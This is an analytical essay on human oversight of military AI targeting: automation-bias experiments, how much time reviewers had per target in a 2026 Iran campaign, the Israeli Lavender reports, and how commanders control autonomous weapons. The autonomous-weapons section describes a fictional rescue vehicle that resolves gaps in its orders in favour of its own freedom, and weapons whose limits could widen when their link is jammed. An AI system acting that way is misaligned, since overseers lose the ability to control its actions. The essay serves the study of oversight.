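In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) ran a much larger experiment, with 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China, Russia and Japan. The respondents had to identify whether an aircraft belonged to their own military or an adversary's from features such as the shape of its wings and tail. After five practice rounds with feedback, they judged ten aircraft. They had 10 or 7 seconds for each, and some features were partly or completely hidden.

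In eight of the nine conditions, a supposed team member gave advice after the respondent's first answer, and the respondent could then keep that answer or change it. The researchers randomly varied whether this adviser was an "AI algorithm" or a human analyst, whether it had "undergone extensive testing and training" or was still in training, and whether its advice was right. In the ninth condition, the respondent got no advice and could not change the answer.

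Horowitz and Kahn scored each respondent's background in AI by combining factual knowledge, familiarity and experience. In their statistical model, people with the lowest scores had a 20% chance of switching after AI advice. The chance rose to 25% for people with somewhat higher scores and fell to 16% for those with the highest. They compare this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how much they know.

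These percentages count every switch, whether the advice was right or wrong. The drop to 16% could therefore mean that knowledgeable people ignored more wrong advice, more right advice or both. Another analysis in the study suggests that knowledge improved people's choices. Among respondents who had done badly in practice, the share of switches that corrected a mistake rather than creating one rose from about 50% to nearly 70% as AI background increased. But the figures for the most knowledgeable depend on relatively few people, since only 25 of about 9,000 respondents answered both factual questions about AI correctly.

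Some of the switching was probably sensible. The average respondent got 2.65 of the five practice aircraft right, barely better than guessing. A person who is guessing has good reason to take advice from a well-tested system. People who got every practice aircraft right switched after AI advice 18% of the time, compared with over 25% for those who got none right.

### The experiment at West Point

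In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point. They invited 529 cadets from a compulsory course in international relations, and 236 completed the survey. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the nine-country survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university.

The researchers measured errors only in the easier rounds with AI advice, because in the harder rounds a hidden feature made it impossible to check the advice against the picture. They counted respondents who switched their answer to match the advice as following it.

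| | West Point cadets | Matched public |
|---|---|---|
| Trials counted | 516 | 1,592 |
| Followed wrong advice | 20 (3.9%) | 143 (9.0%) |
| Rejected right advice, as the researchers counted it | 229 (44.4%) | 718 (45.1%) |
| Predicted chance of following advice when it was wrong | 8.3% | 18.2% |

The 3.9% and 9.0% figures are too low as measures of how often wrong advice misled people, because they seem to include trials in which the advice was right. If 236 cadets each did five easier rounds and four of the nine conditions involved AI advice, there should be about 524 trials with advice, which is close to the 516 in the table. The advice was right in about half of these trials, so it could not have misled anyone in them. When only trials with wrong advice are counted, the cadets made 20 errors in about 258 trials (8%), and the public made 143 in about 796 (18%).

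These rates are close to those in the last row of the table, which come from a separate statistical model of the trials with wrong advice. The model adjusts for age, sex, practice score, trust in AI and AI background. Its 95% confidence intervals are 4.4% to 12.1% for the cadets and 15.0% to 21.3% for the public. On either measure, the cadets followed wrong advice less than half as often as the public.

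The figures for rejecting correct advice are much harder to interpret. If the advice was correct in about 258 of the cadets' trials, 229 rejections would mean that they rejected nearly 90% of it. More likely, the count includes trials in which a cadet had already answered correctly and kept that answer after the AI gave the same one. The cadets got 77% of the practice aircraft right, so this would have happened often. Kahn and colleagues conclude that algorithm aversion was far more common than automation bias in both groups, but these counts do not establish that. They also caution that their measure cannot separate distrust of the AI from confidence in one's first answer.

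The cadets' resistance to wrong advice is better supported, but its cause is uncertain. The researchers suggest that military education and training with AI helped, but say they cannot prove it. Cadets did know more about AI and were more sceptical of it. More of the public agreed than disagreed that AI is more accurate than humans, by 27 percentage points, while more cadets disagreed than agreed, by 7 points. Yet in the researchers' statistical model, neither AI background nor trust in AI predicted who would follow wrong advice, and the gap between the groups remained after adjusting for both. The researchers tested only for a steady increase or decrease, so they would probably have missed a rise and fall like the one in the nine-country survey. West Point also selects its students, so the difference may have existed before they arrived.

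Timing is another possible cause, because the public took the survey in 2022 and the cadets in 2025. Kahn and colleagues argue that this gap matters little, because the aircraft task does not depend on knowledge of technology and the average person has probably not learned much about AI since 2022. But they accept that some of the cadets' higher AI scores reflect three more years of exposure to AI tools.

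The cadets also switched more often when told that the adviser had been extensively tested (8.5% of cases) than when told it was still in training (4.6%). Whether the adviser was an AI or a human made little difference. The public switched about equally often at both levels of testing. The cadets' response is sensible if the description is accurate and the tests resembled the task.

The respondents were cadets rather than experienced officers, and a 12-minute survey cannot reproduce the conditions of a night shift in a targeting cell. The experiment also could not measure errors of omission, because respondents could change an answer only if they received advice. Each respondent saw only ten aircraft, and the advice was wrong about half the time, so the experiment did not test how people respond to a machine that has been right for weeks, when automation bias may be strongest.

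### Israeli personnel and a replica targeting system

*Black Box Warfare*, published in July 2026, came closer to real targeting. Yahli Shereshevsky, Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross built a replica of an AI decision-support system that a military uses for targeting. They then ran two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel, according to the abstract reproduced by Schneier (2026) in *AI for Military Support*.

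*The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (Shereshevsky, 2026) reports that the participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from the software. The difference was largest when the strike would cause high collateral damage, meaning harm to civilians and their property. It disappeared when participants received more detailed information. The researchers found no evidence of automation bias.

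This result seriously challenges the common assumption that soldiers will defer to a machine. It also conflicts with the claim, mentioned earlier, that high stakes make automation bias worse, since these participants were most wary of the software when the most civilians were at risk. Shereshevsky points out that legal and ethical scholars often assume automation bias in targeting without evidence, and says that his own findings come from a single study with clear limitations.

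Comparing two sources of advice shows only which one people trust more. Participants who approved 90% of the bad strikes recommended by each source would show no more deference to the machine than to the human officers, but they would still be poor reviewers. Preferring the officers is an error only if the software deserved at least as much trust. To tell caution from aversion to the software, researchers need to know which recommendations were right, as Kahn and colleagues did in their aircraft study.

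The Israeli result is compatible with the reports that some Maven users relied on it too much. The Israeli participants were deciding whether to approve a strike and could see the likely harm to civilians. The American artillery targeter who kept clicking "accept" was approving only potential targets. People may be wary of a machine when making the final decision but careless at the earlier steps that lead to it. If so, an experiment on the final decision would miss much of the problem.

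Some over-reliance may come from organisational procedures rather than individual psychology. If a unit's standard procedure requires staff to trust a system more than its accuracy warrants, Kahn and colleagues attribute the resulting errors to the organisation. Experiments on people working alone would not detect this cause.

### When right advice looks wrong

A reviewer can compare the label "rocket launcher" with the image, but a commander whose software recommends a plan of attack may have nothing similar to check. Simpson argues in *AlphaGo's Move 37 and Its Implications for AI‑Supported Military Decision‑Making* that some of the most valuable recommendations will look like mistakes.

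His example comes from the board game Go. In 2016, the program AlphaGo played Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, and its 37th move in the second game shocked the expert commentators. One of the judges later recalled thinking it was a bad move. AlphaGo estimated that a human would have played it one time in 10,000. Later analysis suggested that the move won the game.

Simpson calls this "unpredictable brilliance" and imagines a military equivalent in which software recommends sending a tank into a town. Commanders would normally send infantry, because tanks are vulnerable in close terrain. The software may have calculated that enemy infantry are very unlikely to be nearby and that the tank can reach a crucial bridge before the enemy finishes fortifying it. If the commander cannot see those calculations, the plan looks reckless. The commander could waste scarce forces and get soldiers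 killed by following it, or give up a decisive advantage by rejecting it.

In Simpson's view, the commander can judge a recommendation only by how reliable the system's recommendations are in general. Training with the system provides a track record, but Simpson accepts that this helps only up to a point, because an exercise cannot fully reproduce a real enemy, who adapts.

A system's overall accuracy can also be the wrong figure to use when a recommendation looks absurd. Suppose a system makes 1,000 recommendations, of which 950 are right, and an experienced commander finds 10 of the right ones and 30 of the wrong ones absurd. The system is right 95% of the time overall, but only 25% of the time when its advice looks absurd. A commander who accepted the absurd-looking recommendations because of the overall figure would accept three wrong ones for every right one. With different numbers,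 most of the absurd-looking advice might be right. That may be true of AlphaGo, which could test unusual moves in a huge number of games against itself under fixed rules. Armies cannot replay a war in this way, but they could record which recommendations surprised commanders in exercises and how those turned out.

Fear of blame also gives commanders a reason to reject advice that looks wrong, even if it is right. A commander who rejects such advice can defend the decision by pointing to accepted military practice, and research cited by Kahn and colleagues indicates that people blame harmful inaction less than harmful action.

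Simpson's own account of responsibility, however, would push commanders toward accepting recommendations. He argues that a commander who uses an authorised system according to its guidance should not be blamed if a recommendation turns out badly, because responsibility rests mainly with the institutions that approved and regulate the system. Once the commander has confirmed that the system suits the situation, he expects there will be little left to do but accept its advice. Under such a rule, commanders could avoid almost all personal risk by accepting the advice, but not by rejecting it. The rule would be reasonable if the institutions had tested the system in conditions like the commander's. If they had not, it would discourage the commander, the only person in a position to notice the difference, from acting on it.

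## Finding time to review each target

Reviewers can catch a wrong recommendation only if they have time to check it. Even a well-trained reviewer who distrusts the software may mistakenly approve a strike on a crane truck if 800 more targets are waiting and the attack starts at dawn. The press has published many figures on the speed of recent campaigns, but few show how long anyone spent checking a target.

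### What a full check involves

Somebody has to answer at least five questions before an attack on the vehicle labelled "rocket launcher". Staff can prepare some of the answers in advance, especially for fixed targets such as buildings.

| Question | What staff can do in advance | What has to wait |
|---|---|---|
| Identity: is it really a launcher? | For a building, collect evidence over months; for a vehicle, learn what the type looks like | Identify this particular vehicle |
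| Current status: is it still there and still in military use? | Record when someone last confirmed it | Look at a new image |
| Civilians: who is nearby? | Map homes, schools and clinics, and learn when people use them | See who is there now |
| Expected harm: whom would the weapon kill or injure, and what would it damage? | Make estimates for several weapons and times of day | Revise the estimate if people or the target have moved |
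| Law: is the target lawful, and would the civilian harm be excessive compared with the military advantage? | Get legal advice on a fixed site | Confirm that the facts behind the advice still hold |

The answers depend on each other. If the truck drives 300 metres and parks beside a market, it is still a launcher, but staff must look for civilians again, redo the harm estimate and consult the lawyer again. Armed forces are also bringing AI into these later questions, including how to weigh the expected harm to civilians, according to Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026).

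### Prepared targets and targets found during operations

US forces call a target "deliberate" if they select it in advance using intelligence and satellite images. Former military leaders told Albergotti that Centcom keeps a list of targets, which the US has compiled over decades and military lawyers scrutinise. Human reviewers then look at each target again in the 24 to 48 hours before a strike. This last review can reasonably be short if the earlier work was good and little has changed. But the former leaders described common practice, so their account doesn't establish how carefully reviewers looked at each target in 2026.

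A launcher that drives out of a tunnel has no such file, so staff have to answer all five questions before it fires or disappears. Albergotti reports that the military mostly uses AI for unknown or moving targets like this one, so AI speeds up the discovery of the targets that people have checked least.

Prepared targets, which probably included the Minab school, carry a different risk, because a reviewer may assume that earlier staff did the checking.

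### The pace of the campaign in Iran

US forces hit 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war and more than 2,000 in its first days, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Military Relying on AI as Tool to Speed Iran Operations* (2026). Admiral Cooper called this nearly double the scale of the opening assault on Iraq in 2003. After 38 days, the total was more than 13,000, Lieutenant Colonel Patricia Brennan writes in The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran*. That is an average of about 340 a day. The pace was fastest at the start, and CSIS estimated that it settled at between 300 and 500 targets a day after three weeks, Newsmax reports.

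Jessica Dorsey, who studies military AI and law at Utrecht University, points out in Banker's *AI "държи изпити" на бойното поле в Иран* (2026) that US forces hit about 2,000 targets in Iran in four days, while the coalition fighting Islamic State took the first six months of its campaign to hit that many. The pace in Iran was therefore about 45 times as fast. Software probably explains only part of the difference, since planners had spent decades listing fixed sites in Iran, while Islamic State had taken most of its territory only recently.

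### Why these totals do not give minutes per target

At 1,000 targets in 24 hours, the average gap between one target and the next is 86 seconds. The time spent reviewing each target can be longer because several reviewers can work at once. With 100 reviewers on duty at all times, each could spend 2 hours and 24 minutes on a target and still keep up. With five, each would have about seven minutes.

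The number of people who review targets is not public. Tech Brew reports that identifying targets took 2,000 intelligence analysts during the 2003 invasion of Iraq and apparently about 20 people in Iran. These figures count the people who identified targets and do not show how many others reviewed the targets.

The totals also leave out work done before the war and time spent on targets that reviewers rejected. DefenseScoop quotes Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, as saying "13,000 targets in 38 days", while Breaking Defense's *'Insatiable appetite' for AI* counts 13,000 airstrikes. One target can take several strikes, and a single file may cover several buildings, so the number of reviews could be higher or lower than 13,000.

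Official claims about speed don't show how long a person spent looking at a target either. Stanley (2026), in *Written Statement for the Record*, told a House subcommittee that Maven and a related data platform had cut targeting timelines "from days into seconds". Stanley also said that the time needed to synchronise targeting in Centcom's region fell from weeks to hours. These figures seem to describe different processes.

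### Twenty reviewers and a thousand targets

Review time can run out quickly. Suppose 20 reviewers work 12 hours each and have to approve 1,000 targets. Together they have 240 hours, or 14.4 minutes per target. If two people must check each target independently, each has 7.2 minutes.

Nobody can work for 12 hours without a break, and some proposals will be wrong. Each row of the table includes the assumptions of the rows above it.

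| Assumption | Minutes if one person checks each target | Minutes each if two people check |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewers work all 12 hours and approve everything | 14.4 | 7.2 |
| Breaks and handovers take two of the 12 hours | 12.0 | 6.0 |
| Reviewers reject one target in five, so they must check 1,250 to approve 1,000 | 9.6 | 4.8 |

The last row implies that reviewers who reject more targets have less time for each one, because they must also check replacements to reach 1,000. A commander who sets a daily number of strikes therefore makes careful review harder. The commander could avoid this by setting the number of review hours instead and accepting however many targets pass review.

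Averages also hide differences between targets. Suppose checking a prepared target takes eight minutes and checking a newly found one takes 40. Checking 900 prepared targets and 100 new ones takes 11,200 minutes, which fits within the original 14,400. Checking 700 prepared targets and 300 new ones takes 17,600 minutes, which doesn't fit, even though the total is still 1,000 targets.

This change in the mix may happen in any long campaign. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026), a Newsweek article, cites Axios in saying that by July Cooper had reportedly told the White House and the Pentagon that the list of designated targets in Iran was mostly exhausted. Once a prepared list runs out, forces have to stop, return to old targets or find new ones, and new ones need the longest checks.

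Targets also don't arrive evenly. At 14.4 minutes each, the 20 reviewers can handle about 83 targets an hour. If 300 arrive in the first hour, 217 will still be waiting when it ends, and the last will wait another 2.6 hours. By then, the truck may have moved and the street may have filled with people, so the reviewer will need a new image. To finish all 300 within the hour, reviewers could spend only four minutes on each target.

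Specialists can cause even longer delays. Suppose all 20 reviewers share one legal adviser, and a consultation takes ten minutes on average. If questions arrive at random and consultations vary widely in length, a standard formula from queueing theory gives the average wait:

average wait = average consultation × (share of time busy / (1 − share of time busy))

When an adviser is busy 80% of the time, reviewers wait an average of 40 minutes before the adviser takes up their question. At 90%, they wait 90 minutes, although the number of questions has risen by only an eighth, from 4.8 to 5.4 an hour. At six questions an hour, the queue grows without limit. With 83 targets an hour, this happens if reviewers raise questions on roughly 7% of them. Reviewers who see such a queue may stop asking, and the log will then show fewer legal doubts.

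Fatigue is harder to measure in minutes, because a reviewer in the eleventh hour of a shift may need longer for the same check or catch fewer errors in the same time. Stanley describes analysts spending 16-hour days watching drone video before Maven, and gives fatigue as one reason for automating the work. Software can take over that search, but if it finds ten times as many objects, people may get just as tired checking its results. Haste also weakens judgement directly. Gupta (2026), in *There is no battlefield exception to human-centered AI*, describes a civilian experiment in which a 30-second limit roughly tripled the odds that participants followed a faulty AI.

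All these results depend on the number of staff. *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) cites a book's claim that Maven has accelerated targeting to 5,000 targets in a single day. This is probably how many targets the system can process, since it is five times the number hit on the first day in Iran. With 5,000 targets, 20 reviewers would have 2.9 minutes for each target. Keeping the original 14.4 minutes per target would take 100 reviewers, who would also need more lawyers and more new images.

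### Israel's Lavender and Gospel

In its war in Gaza, the Israeli army has used a system called Gospel (Habsora in Hebrew) to recommend buildings and other sites as targets, and one called Lavender to help identify people as suspected militants. Aviv Kochavi, a former head of the army, said in 2023 that staff had once produced about 50 targets a year in Gaza, while a machine used in the 2021 war produced 100 a day.

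In April 2024, the journalist Yuval Abraham reported on Lavender in +972 Magazine, drawing on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers. One source said he spent about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a bombing, mainly to check that the person Lavender had marked was a man. Sources also said the army knew from a sample that the system was wrong in about 10% of cases.

A reviewer who spent 20 seconds on each target could get through 1,000 in less than six hours. If the source described the check correctly, more time would not have helped much, because confirming that a target is male can reveal that Lavender marked a woman by mistake, but not that it wrongly linked a man to Hamas.

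The army rejected this account in a statement published by the Guardian, saying that it does not use an AI system that identifies militants or predicts whether someone is one. It called Lavender a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources and said that its directives require analysts to examine each target independently. Abraham's sources said that nobody required them to look at the raw intelligence, so the two sides disagree about what the check involved as well as how long it took. Both accounts of the check could be accurate if the directives required an independent examination but staff did not follow them.

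Later retellings have broadened the claim. Common Dreams' *Israel Accused of Using AI to Pick Iran Targets* (2026) quotes the journalist Jacob Ward saying that Israel "approved kills in 20 seconds", as though this were an established figure for the whole system. It also quotes Trita Parsi of the Quincy Institute saying that Israel appears to be using AI in Iran without any human oversight. His example is the bombing of a Tehran park called "Police Park", which has nothing to do with the police. The name may well have misled a machine, but it could also have misled a hurried analyst working from a list of place names.

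Georgia Tech's *US Military Leans Into AI for Attack on Iran* (2026), by an international relations scholar who served as a US naval intelligence officer, describes both Lavender and Gospel as decision-support systems and says that people make the final decisions. This contradicts the claim that no human was involved, but not the claim that the human took 20 seconds. The experiment in which Israeli personnel showed no automation bias gives some reason to doubt that they accept whatever software suggests, but the participants were not reviewing dozens of real targets a day.

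The 20-second figure is best read as testimony about how some officers worked during part of the war. Showing how common the practice was would require records of how long each file was open, what the reviewer looked at and who else had checked it.

### The argument over speed

Critics of fast targeting argue that approval can become a formality even if a person approves every strike. Craig Jones, who studies the work of military lawyers, told the Guardian that AI recommends targets "much quicker in some ways than the speed of thought" (quoted in Fortune, 2026). CIGI's *When Algorithms Accelerate War, What Happens to Human Judgment?* argues that if a headquarters measures success by the speed and number of strikes, a reviewer who stops to question one makes its results look worse.

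Members of Congress heard this argument on 16 September 2026, at a hearing of the House's Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission. Witnesses said that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over decisions made with AI (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). The witnesses included researchers from Amnesty International USA, Human Rights Watch and the Carnegie Endowment. The commission's page for the hearing, *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain*, lists Abraham's article on Lavender among the documents for the record, but submitting an article does not verify its claims.

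Faster data processing could also, in principle, leave people more time for judgement. Joseph Votel, a retired general who once led Centcom, favours using AI in target selection because it can go through data much faster than people, Task & Purpose reports. War on the Rocks' *The Machine Staff* describes a 2025 test at Nellis Air Force Base in which software produced plans in less than a minute, and 97% of them were viable. Human planners took about 19 minutes, and 48% of their plans were viable. The comparison overstates the software's advantage, because the vendor had cleaned and translated the data beforehand, and an operator called the output an "80 percent solution" that experienced planners still had to finish.

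Even so, saving 18 minutes per plan would be valuable. A headquarters could use the time to check the plan, or it could request 18 more plans and review each for less than a minute. The software allows both, so whether speed helps or harms review depends largely on how commanders use the time.

People will be under pressure to cut the checking, because once analysis is fast, checking looks like the cause of the delay. The Cipher Brief's *AI Is Speeding Up Intelligence, But Not the System Around It* notes that an analyst may get machine-generated results in seconds but wait hours or days for other agencies to respond, or for someone to validate the sources and approve the report.

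During the Iran war, an analyst used a chatbot to examine intelligence about a Chinese ship's cargo, according to The Moderate Voice's *A False AI Report Nearly Started a War With China*, which relays CNN's reporting. The chatbot wrongly concluded that the ship was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme, and the analyst used AI again to turn this into a standard report. US forces were preparing to board the ship, with aircraft already in the air, when officials rechecked the intelligence and found the error. They had time to do this because sending people to a ship is slow, but a missile strike planned in minutes may not leave time for a second check.

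Some tasks that AI speeds up require much less review than strikes do. According to Brennan, Lieutenant General Michael Conley, who leads the Air Force's special operations command, credits AI with cutting the time threat intelligence takes to reach a cockpit from 20 or 30 minutes to two or three seconds. An aircraft flying at 800 kilometres an hour covers more than 260 kilometres in 20 minutes, so the slower warnings could arrive long after the crew needed them. A false warning may cause an unnecessary detour or spoil a mission, but it doesn't usually kill anyone. This is a strong reason to send such warnings immediately, but it has little bearing on how quickly people should approve strikes.

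The benefit of a fast strike also depends on the target. A crew defending a ship against an incoming missile may have only seconds to act, and there may be only a few minutes to strike a launcher that is about to fire, but a factory will still be there the next day. Commanders may want to hit fixed sites on the first day to achieve surprise or disable air defences, but for many other buildings they choose the deadline themselves. Postponing those strikes would give reviewers more time for moving targets, where strikes cannot be postponed.

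Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment, one of the September witnesses, doubts that the haste in Iran was worth it. He told O'Connor in November that leaders had "conflated speed/scale with military victory" and that operators had "exceedingly small" windows for reviewing intelligence, though he did not say how many minutes they had. Iran was still attacking US forces in the region nearly nine months after the war began, which supports his point that a high target count doesn't guarantee success, but doesn't show that a slower campaign would have gone better.

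Brennan's assessment, also from November, is more favourable to AI. She says the technology has real operational advantages but argues that analysts must still know when to question its recommendations. To do this, they need training and a schedule in which one difficult question doesn't delay the review of hundreds of other targets.

Larry Lewis, a former adviser to the US government on reducing civilian harm, is more concerned with what happens after a strike. He told O'Connor that the biggest risk is whether "anyone checks the answer afterwards", because otherwise a military cannot tell whether its tools are making things better or worse. Investigators can do these checks without using up time needed before an attack, and they can check only a sample of targets. If they spent two hours on each of one in 20 of the 13,000 targets, they would need 1,300 hours, or about three people working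 12-hour shifts for the 38 days of the campaign.

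## Giving orders to a system that will act on its own

Instead of reviewing targets one at a time, a commander can approve a whole class of them in advance by activating an autonomous weapon, which then attacks whatever its sensors match to a stored description. Boulanin, Bruun and Goussac (2021), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*, point out that the decision to use force then comes earlier than with other weapons and depends on assumptions about the situation at the time of the attack. The people who set up the weapon may not know exactly what it will hit, where or when.

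### From a purpose to settings

Suppose a commander wants to get a supply convoy through a valley where rocket launchers may be hidden. A human subordinate could act on the order "protect the convoy", but an autonomous weapon needs settings, each of which depends on an assumption.

| Setting | Invented order | Assumption behind it |
|---|---|---|
| Target type | Vehicles whose shape and heat match a rocket launcher | No harmless vehicle in the area matches |
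| Area | A strip along the road, 2 km long and 2 km wide | The launchers that threaten the convoy are inside it |
| Duration | 06:00 to 07:00 | The convoy is on schedule |
| Number of engagements | At most two | Two attacks are enough, and worth the risk of two mistakes |
| Conditions for stopping | The convoy leaves the road, or the radio link fails | The weapon can detect both events |

These settings leave out most of the purpose. They miss some dangers to the convoy, such as a pickup truck with a machine gun, and they cover some vehicles that are no danger to it, such as a launcher whose crew is trying to surrender. They also include no alternative to attacking, whereas a subordinate might suggest that the convoy wait an hour. If the convoy turns back at 06:10, neither stopping condition applies because it is still on the road, so the weapon stays active until 07:00 with nothing left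 to protect.

A commander can add conditions, but only for events that somebody has foreseen and a sensor can recognise. With human subordinates, armies deal with this limit by explaining the reason for an order. Australian doctrine, quoted in *Meaningful Human Command*, requires a "commander's intent" that gives the operation's purpose, method and end state, so that subordinates can act sensibly when no further orders arrive. A weapon's settings describe part of the method but not its purpose, so the weapon cannot detect when the method no longer serves that purpose.

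### Three kinds of control

Boulanin, Davison and colleagues (2020), in *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, a joint report from SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, and the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), describe three kinds of control over an autonomous weapon:

- **Limits on the weapon** include the settings in the table, the type and number of its munitions, and fail-safe mechanisms that switch it off or destroy it if it goes outside its limits.
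- **Limits on the environment** keep people and objects that the weapon might wrongly attack out of the area. On land, forces can put up barriers and warning signs. At sea and in the air, they can declare an exclusion zone and warn civilian ships and aircraft by radio.
- **Human-machine interaction during use** means that a person watches the weapon and can veto an attack or switch the weapon off.

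Interaction gives people little control over a system if attacks happen faster than they can react, if an enemy can jam the radio link, or if the operator cannot see what is near the target. In those cases, limits on the weapon and the environment have to make up for the lack of control. A ship facing many missiles at once may have to let its defences fire without a person approving each shot. This can be acceptable because few civilian objects move like an incoming missile and the crew can warn other traffic to stay away.

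Nobody can supervise a buried landmine, so armies relied on fences and warning signs to compensate. These did not protect civilians well enough, and a 1997 treaty banned anti-personnel mines.

A town is similarly difficult because forces can rarely keep civilians out and many civilian vehicles look like military ones. Boulanin and colleagues' basic requirement is that the user be reasonably certain of the weapon's effects. If people can't supervise the weapon or clear the area, and narrower settings don't provide that certainty either, it follows that the commander should not activate it.

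Boulanin and colleagues expect weapons that target people to need human supervision in all circumstances, because a soldier can surrender or be wounded at any moment, and no setting made beforehand can allow for that. They accept that a commander might do without supervision in some narrow circumstances if the weapon attacks only objects.

Project Ploughshares' *Agentic warfare and the role of the human*, a commentary from a Canadian peace organisation, asks whether control is meaningful if a person supervises a drone fleet but cannot intervene in real time. Under the SIPRI-ICRC approach, the answer depends on what the fleet may attack and what else is in the area. Control may be adequate if the fleet can attack only warships and is over an empty stretch of sea, but it probably isn't if the same fleet is over a harbour full of ferries.

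### One order at two sizes

The invented order covers 4 square kilometres. Suppose the commander extends the strip to all 20 kilometres of road through the valley, so that it covers 40. On the screen, this might change a single number. Now suppose the valley has an average of 0.5 protected objects per square kilometre that resemble the target, such as crane trucks:

expected lookalikes = lookalikes per square kilometre × area

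The small area contains 0.5 × 4 = 2 lookalike trucks on average, and the large one contains 0.5 × 40 = 20. If the trucks are scattered at random, the chance that an area contains none is e^(−expected lookalikes), which is about 14% for the small area and roughly one in 500 million for the large one.

The limit of two engagements caps the number of mistakes but doesn't make each attack more likely to hit the right target. Suppose there is one real launcher, the weapon cannot tell it from a crane truck, and it attacks the first match it finds. The first attack would hit the launcher one time in three in a small area with two crane trucks, and one time in 21 in a large area with 20. A better sensor that ruled out nine in ten crane trucks would leave an average of 0.2 in the small area and 2 in the large one, still a tenfold difference.

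Commanders usually start with the place where they most expect to find launchers, so extending the area tends to add crane trucks faster than launchers and lower the share of correct attacks. If launchers were spread as evenly as crane trucks, the larger area would contain ten times as many of both, and the share would stay about the same.

A longer duration has a similar effect, because vehicles keep arriving. Suppose four new crane trucks an hour enter the small area and about as many leave. The large area's boundary is 5.5 times as long (44 kilometres instead of 8), so if trucks cross every kilometre of boundary equally often, 22 an hour enter the large area.

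| Time since activation | Lookalikes that have been in the small area | Lookalikes that have been in the large area |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 2 | 20 |
| 1 hour | 6 | 42 |
| 6 hours | 26 | 152 |

After four and a half hours, the weapon in the small area has been near as many lookalikes as the large area contained at the start. The commander's information also goes out of date. A drone survey that shows an empty road at 05:50 is weak evidence of what will be there at 11:50, when a market may have opened. The commander could give a 20-minute order and renew it after each new look at the area, instead of giving one order for six hours. The same vehicles would pass through, but the 17 renewals would each give a person a chance to notice a change.

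### Mode errors

An operator can choose suitable settings but be wrong about which ones are active. A mode is a setting that determines what the system does by itself and what it leaves to the operator. *Common Metrics to Benchmark Human-Machine Teams (HMT)* (2020) defines a mode error as a difference between the actual and intended modes, caused either by the person selecting the wrong mode or by miscommunication between person and machine.

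Suppose a targeting system has an "advise" mode, in which tapping a vehicle on the map adds it to a list for review, and an "engage" mode, in which the same tap authorises an attack. The night shift leaves the system in "engage". In the morning, an operator who believes it is in "advise" taps a lorry to have it reviewed. The operator has read the map correctly and made a sensible decision, but has ordered an attack. The US Patriot air-defence system, which shot down friendly aircraft in 2003, also has an automatic engagement mode.

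*Survey of Human Models for Verification of Human-Machine Systems* (2023) lists design flaws that lead to such confusion in aviation, and each could occur in the invented system. The operator may misunderstand what the tap is for. The software may change modes without a command, for example by returning to a default after a restart. A control may do the same thing in every mode but one, so operators learn a habit that is usually harmless. The display may also give no sign that the mode has changed.

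According to *Joint Activity Design Heuristics for Enhancing Human-Machine Collaboration* (2025), which is about automated systems in general, a display should show the current mode, how the system works in it, its goals and what would make it switch to another mode. The last is especially useful for a weapon. An operator who sees only "advise" may be falsely reassured, so the display could instead read "Advise; changes to engage if a missile is detected", which warns of the switch before it happens.

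Confirmation can catch some of these errors before they do harm. Radio operators use read-back, in which the receiver repeats an order and the sender checks it. If a commander types 40 instead of 4, an "Are you sure?" box is unlikely to help, because the commander believes the order is correct. A read-back of "20 kilometres of road, about 20 vehicles that may resemble the target" gives the commander a number that looks wrong. But if the system asks people to confirm every trivial order, they will learn to press "yes" without reading.

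### When the link is slow or lost

An order that is right when the operator gives it may be wrong by the time the weapon carries it out. Boulanin and colleagues report that the delay between a user's decision and the weapon's response can range from milliseconds to minutes. During a 30-second delay, a lorry travelling at 60 kilometres an hour covers 500 metres.

If the operator sends an order and gets no reply, either the order or the reply may have been lost. Repeating "hold fire" does no harm, but sending "attack one more vehicle" three times could authorise three attacks. An order like that needs a serial number so the weapon can discard copies.

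The commander must decide beforehand what the weapon should do if contact fails, because no new order can reach it after that. It can switch off, return to a set place, destroy itself or carry on within its limits. Each option has risks. A drone that switches off may crash into a house, one that returns may lead the enemy to its base, and one that destroys itself may injure people below. An order that expires at a fixed time will end even if contact is lost.

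*Meaningful Human Command* illustrates the problem with a fictional rescue in which an uncrewed ground vehicle has to carry an unconscious soldier to surgery. The commander speaks the order, chooses one of three routes and tells the vehicle to put concealment before speed. If a change of route would add more than 5% to the journey, the vehicle is to notify the commander and recommend what to do. The vehicle repeats the mission, the route and the main limits before it leaves. A fallen tree then blocks the track, and the only suitable detour would add 7%. The vehicle tries to report this, but the message doesn't get through, and it takes the detour anyway. The commander approves the detour when contact returns.

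The chapter presents this as the initiative that armies want from subordinates. In a rescue, it probably is, since waiting beside the tree could have killed the soldier. But the order required a report above 5% without saying whether the vehicle had to wait for an answer or what to do if the report failed, and the software handled these omissions in the way that gave it more freedom.

The same rule would be dangerous in a weapon, because an enemy could give the weapon more freedom by jamming its link. Losing contact should therefore never widen a weapon's limits. It is harder to decide whether losing contact should stop the weapon. A weapon that stops whenever it loses contact is easy to defeat, and militaries build autonomous weapons partly so that they can operate without communications. A commander might reasonably let an attack continue against warships in an area known to be clear of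 civilian traffic. But if the commander was relying on supervision to protect civilians, the attack should stop when contact is lost.

### Spoken and typed orders

A person commanding many drones has no time to enter settings for each one, and developers are trying to replace menus with ordinary language. In January 2026, the Pentagon announced a $100 million contest for software that turns a commander's voice into instructions for drone swarms. The later of its five phases include finding and engaging targets, according to The Decoder's *Musk's companies join Pentagon competition for voice-controlled autonomous drone swarms*. This appears to be the Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator challenge, in which one operator directs a mixed fleet of uncrewed vehicles. The results were still not public on 19 November, according to Newsroom America's *Pentagon Advances Software to Let One Operator Command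 Mixed Drone Fleets* (2026), a summary of an official announcement.

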